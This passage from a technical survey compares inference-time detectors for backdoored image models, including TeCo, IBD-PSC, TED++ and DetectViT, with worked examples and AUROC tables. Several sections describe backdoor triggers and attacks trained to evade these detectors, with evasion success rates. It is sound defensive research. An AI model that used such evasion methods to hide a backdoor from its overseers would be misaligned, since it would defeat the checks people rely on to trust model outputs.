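SCALE-UP raises many false alarms. On a CIFAR-10 model with a WaNet backdoor, Hou and colleagues found that it flagged 28.1% of clean images from ordinary classes and 76.7% of clean images from the target class. The SCALE-UP paper itself reports that an attack designed to evade the method lowered the detector's AUROC to 46.7%, but that adding a little random noise then made the attack fail most of the time.

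### Comparing different kinds of damage

A trigger that breaks easily under one disturbance may be robust to another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, use this difference to detect triggers. They found that a backdoored model is about equally robust to most kinds of corruption when the image is clean, but that its robustness varies widely when the image carries a trigger.

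The TeCo detector applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to an image at severities from 1 to 5. For each kind, it records the lowest severity at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and a high score is suspicious. If a clean image's label changes at severity 3 for ten corruptions and at severity 4 for the other five, its score is 0.47. If a triggered image's label changes at severity 1 for five corruptions and never changes for the other ten, its score is 2.36.

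A warp might well produce such a pattern. Dimming a warped image leaves the warp intact, because dimming is another multiplication of pixel values. Noise added after the warp is not itself warped, so the result differs from what the attacker would get by warping a noisy image. STRIP misses WaNet when blending breaks the warp, whereas TeCo can use the same fragility as evidence of a trigger, much as the distortion half of STEP does for sound.

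TeCo instead assumes that triggers resist some types of corruption better than others. It could therefore miss a trigger that still worked in all 75 corrupted copies of an image. That image would get a value of 6 for each of the 15 corruption types and a score of zero, the same score as a clean image whose label always changed at severity 3.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, Liu and colleagues report that TeCo reaches AUROCs of 93.5% for a blended picture, 91.5% for WaNet and 86.8% for sample-specific noise. TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels and no clean data, but without clean data the defender has no obvious way to set the detection threshold. With the threshold fixed at 1, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly on average. It can also need 75 extra predictions per image.

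Liu and colleagues also trained models to evade TeCo. For the sample-specific noise on CIFAR-10, one such model lowered TeCo's AUROC to 59.1%. They stress that evasion reduces the attacker's performance, but here the attack's success rate fell only from 97.2% to 91.7%, and accuracy on clean images only from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same approach was far less effective on traffic signs and on CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 91%.

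### Amplifying the network

Pixel values have a ceiling, but a network's parameters do not. IBD-PSC, the detector of Hou and colleagues, therefore leaves the image unchanged and amplifies the network's batch normalisation layers. Such a layer takes a value a, subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, then rescales and shifts the result:

b = γ (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers the network learned in training. Multiplying both by 1.5 makes b one and a half times as large. The procedure is as follows:

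1. Starting from the end of the network, amplify one more layer at a time until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images.
2. Keep this network, and make four more with one, two, three and four additional layers amplified.
3. Run the input through all five networks and average the probability they give to the original network's label.
4. Flag the input if the average is above 0.9.

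Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the features, that the network assigns any input to the target class once the amplified features are large enough. The predicted label therefore changes for clean images from other classes but not for triggered images. Amplifying the features leaves the image itself unchanged, so a trigger such as a warp, a stripe pattern or sample-specific noise stays intact.

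The proof also suggests that a clean image from the target class should keep its label too, and so be mistaken for an attack. On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC flagged 0.2% of these images when the trigger was an ordinary patch, 18.3% when it was a blended picture, and 69.2% when the attack was WaNet. In the WaNet test, it also flagged 8.2% of clean images from the other classes. If all ten classes are equally common, about 14% of clean images would be flagged, although the AUROC in that test was 98.4%.

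IBD-PSC needs the network's weights, about 100 labelled clean images and batch normalisation layers, which many transformers lack. It also has trouble with source-specific triggers such as TaCT. Le and colleagues measured its AUROC against TaCT at 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on traffic signs. Unlike STRIP, IBD-PSC adds no content from other classes, so its failure must have another cause, which the tests don't identify. When Hou and colleagues trained models to resist the amplification, the lowest AUROC was 81.9%, for WaNet.

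### Saliency without a single region

Other methods also measure which pixels matter but don't require them to form one region. Cognitive Distillation learns the smallest mask that preserves the model's prediction for an image. An unusually small mask is suspicious because it suggests that very little of the image determines the label. The pixels in the mask can be scattered, so the method may be able to detect an image-wide trigger.

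The size of the mask depends on how much of the trigger the backdoor needs. In the earlier example with 16 cells, the dog filled four of them. If two cells of a stripe pattern are enough to produce "airplane", the mask will be smaller than the one for a clean dog. If the backdoor needs eight cells of a warp, the mask will be larger, and the image will pass as clean. Hou and colleagues found that IBD-PSC performed better than Cognitive Distillation at finding poisoned training images on CIFAR-10.

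In *TrojanInterpret*, Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues judge a whole model, rather than a single input, by the size of its saliency values, regardless of where the salient pixels are. They take ordinary images and versions adjusted to excite the network as much or as little as possible, and overlay random patches and noise on them. They then compute a saliency value for every pixel, keep the highest values and count how many fall into each range. A separate classifier, trained on many clean and backdoored networks, uses these counts to decide whether a new network has a backdoor.

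Pilipenko and colleagues tested the method on networks from a 2022 competition, half of which had backdoors. The average AUROC was 84% for image-wide overlays but only 57% for patches. They attribute the difference to the small area of a patch, which barely affects statistics taken over the whole image. SentiNet, by contrast, works better on patches than on overlays.

The exact figures should be treated with caution, because the paper also reports an average accuracy of 96% for the overlays. In the competition data, clean networks outnumber those with overlay backdoors two to one, and at that ratio an accuracy of 96% implies an AUROC of at least 88%. The reported accuracy and AUROC may come from different classifiers. The tests included no warps. A defender would also need a large collection of known backdoored networks to train the classifier.

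### Following an input through the layers

A defender with access to the network's internal activity can look for a triggered input that ends up in the target class without resembling that class along the way. Beatrix, the detector proposed in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, does this with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together. For feature maps Aₖ and Aₗ, the entry is

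Gₖₗ = Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) Aₗ(i, j)

In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the map for yellow squares had the values 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the map for lettering had 5, 4, 3 and 1. Their entry in the Gram matrix is (0 × 5) + (0 × 4) + (0 × 3) + (8 × 1) = 8. Higher-order versions raise the values to a power first, which gives strong responses more weight. Because the sum covers every position, a trigger can change it without occupying a compact region. Beatrix needs both clean images for comparison and access to the network's internals.

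TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics) follows an input from layer to layer. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean images by how close their activations are to the input's, then records the rank of the first image whose true label matches the model's prediction for the input. For a clean airplane photo, the ranks at four layers might be 3, 1, 1 and 1. For a dog photo with a trigger that makes the model predict "airplane", they might be 4, 15, 9 and 1, because the dog photo's activations don't resemble those of airplanes until the last layer.

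A rank shows which clean image is nearest but not how near it is. Suppose clean airplanes usually lie within 3 units of each other, and a triggered dog lies 9 units from the nearest airplane and 10 from the nearest dog. Its rank is 1, the same as a normal airplane's, although it is far from everything. Le and colleagues found that this happens with some backdoors, particularly when there are few clean images. Their detector, TED++, published in October 2025, adds a distance limit:

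1. At each layer, find the clean images of each class that are closest to the input. With five images per class and the default setting, TED++ uses the closest three.
2. Measure the largest distance between any two of these images, and take the maximum over all classes as the limit.
3. If the nearest image of the predicted class is farther away than the limit, replace the rank with the worst possible one, which is the total number of clean images.
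4. Compare the sequence of ranks with those of clean images, using principal component analysis (PCA).

PCA finds the main patterns of variation in the clean sequences. If R is the new sequence and R̂ is its best reconstruction from those patterns, the score is ‖R − R̂‖², the squared size of the part that the patterns can't reproduce. In the dog example, a set of 50 clean images would change the misleading rank of 1 to a rank of 50.

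The limit matters most when clean images are scarce. With two images per class, TED's AUROC for a blended-picture trigger was 36.8% on CIFAR-10 and 14.0% on traffic signs, compared with 88.4% and 85.4% for TED++. TED++ can also work when some classes have no clean images, by substituting the most probable class that has them. When 40% of the classes had none, its average AUROC over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.7% to 88.0%, and its AUROC for WaNet fell from 91.7% to 78.7%.

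Neither method alters the input, so a warp remains intact. Both assume that a triggered input takes an unusual path through the network. Le and colleagues write that this is true of any poisoned input. Their experiments support it for nine attacks, but the cryptographic result in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* shows that it can't be detectably true for every possible backdoor.

### How attention heads divide an image

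*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggers in the attention of vision transformers. These networks divide an image into blocks and pass information between them through several attention heads per layer. Each head weights the blocks, and blocks with higher weights contribute more to a summary of the image. On clean images, the heads usually concentrate on different places, but to a similar degree.

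DetectViT computes two scores from these weights. The first is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of heads in a layer, which measures whether the heads concentrate on the same blocks. The second is the variance of the heads' entropies, which is high when some heads focus narrowly and others spread their attention widely. DetectViT takes the highest value of each score across all layers.

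The table shows invented weights for two heads and four blocks, with entropy in bits.

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Similarity | Variance of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Patch in the fourth block | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| Image-wide pattern | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

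The patch attracts both heads, so the first score is high. The image-wide pattern affects the heads differently and raises the second score. The defender computes both scores for 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated collection, and sets each threshold three standard deviations above that score's mean. An input is suspicious if either score exceeds its threshold.

Huang and colleagues also tested DetectViT on triggers that cover the whole image. Three of their four main attacks used patches, but the fourth, BadVision, used an optimised image-wide pattern to make a captioning model describe an airplane that wasn't there. DetectViT caught 96% of these images and flagged 3% of clean ones. The similarity score alone caught none of the triggered images, so the detection came entirely from the variance of entropy. Additional tests included a low-frequency pattern, where the AUROC was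 97%, and an optimised blended pattern, where it rounded to 100%. All three image-wide triggers were additive, and the study tested no warp, so it's unclear whether moving the image's existing content would disturb the heads in the same way.

In the same experiments, TeCo's AUROC was 52% for the low-frequency pattern and 42% for the blended one, while SCALE-UP reached 95% and 91%. TeCo's AUROC was also low for two optimised patches, at 63% and 51%. Those triggers may have been robust to every kind of corruption, which would give them low TeCo scores, but the study doesn't report the severities at which the labels changed.

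DetectViT needs no class labels or probabilities, so it also works for models that write captions. It does need access to the attention weights and a network that has a summary token. In theory, a threshold of three standard deviations flags about 0.15% of clean images per score. In the main tests, the FRR ranged from 0.17% to 5.94%, and it rose to as much as 13.7% with some other calibration sets.

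Huang and colleagues call their two signals "unavoidable fingerprints" of backdoors in vision transformers because attacks trained to suppress them lost much of their effect. But when BadVision was trained this way, DetectViT caught none of the triggered images, and the attack still succeeded on 35% of them, down from 99%.

### Scores on the same triggers

The table gives AUROCs in per cent, and each row comes from one study. In the rows from Le and colleagues, the first figure in each pair is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for German traffic signs. TED and TED++ had five clean images per class in those rows. In the rows from Hou and colleagues, the second figure is for 200 ImageNet classes. The DetectViT figure is for ImageNet. IAD is the visible pattern computed for each image, and TaCT is source-specific.

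| Detector | Study | Blended picture | WaNet | IAD | TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | Le and colleagues | 68.8 / 62.2 | 72.5 / 30.1 | 96.6 / 89.7 | 60.0 / 49.7 |
| IBD-PSC | Le and colleagues | 99.5 / 91.2 | 97.4 / 88.6 | 100 / 96.3 | 83.4 / 48.8 |
| TED | Le and colleagues | 99.2 / 93.2 | 96.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 93.8 | 68.6 / 84.4 |
| TED++ | Le and colleagues | 92.1 / 99.6 | 91.7 / 91.4 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 100 / 91.7 |
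| TeCo | Hou and colleagues | 67.5 / 95.8 | 92.3 / 90.3 | 90.9 / 92.7 | – |
| IBD-PSC | Hou and colleagues | 99.8 / 98.9 | 98.4 / 96.7 | 98.3 / 99.4 | – |
| DetectViT | Huang and colleagues | 100 | – | – | – |

Every detector tested on WaNet except SCALE-UP had an AUROC of at least 88% in both of its tests, whereas STRIP performed at chance in Le and colleagues' experiments. Source-specific triggers such as TaCT's remain harder to detect, and only TED++ exceeded 90% on TaCT in both tests.

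Small differences between the rows mean little. The published AUROCs and detection scores for TED and TED++ are consistent with test sets of only 50 clean and 50 triggered images. With test sets that small, an AUROC of 92% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the gap between TED++ and IBD-PSC on WaNet could be due to chance.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. For the blended picture on traffic signs, IBD-PSC's AUROC was 91.2%, but its F1 score was only 0.36. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of triggered inputs that the detector catches and the share of its alarms that are real, so at least one of these must have been low at the threshold used.

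Newer image-wide overlays can still evade several of these methods. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested a faint pattern over the whole image that needed only about one poisoned training example in 10,000. Beatrix and IBD-PSC typically caught fewer than 10% of the triggered images. SCALE-UP caught more, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its aggressive settings. Their explanation is consistent with the high false alarm rates Hou and colleagues found for SCALE-UP.

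Good results on images may not carry over to other data either. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC to time-series forecasting models and reported average AUROCs ranging from 30% to 61%.
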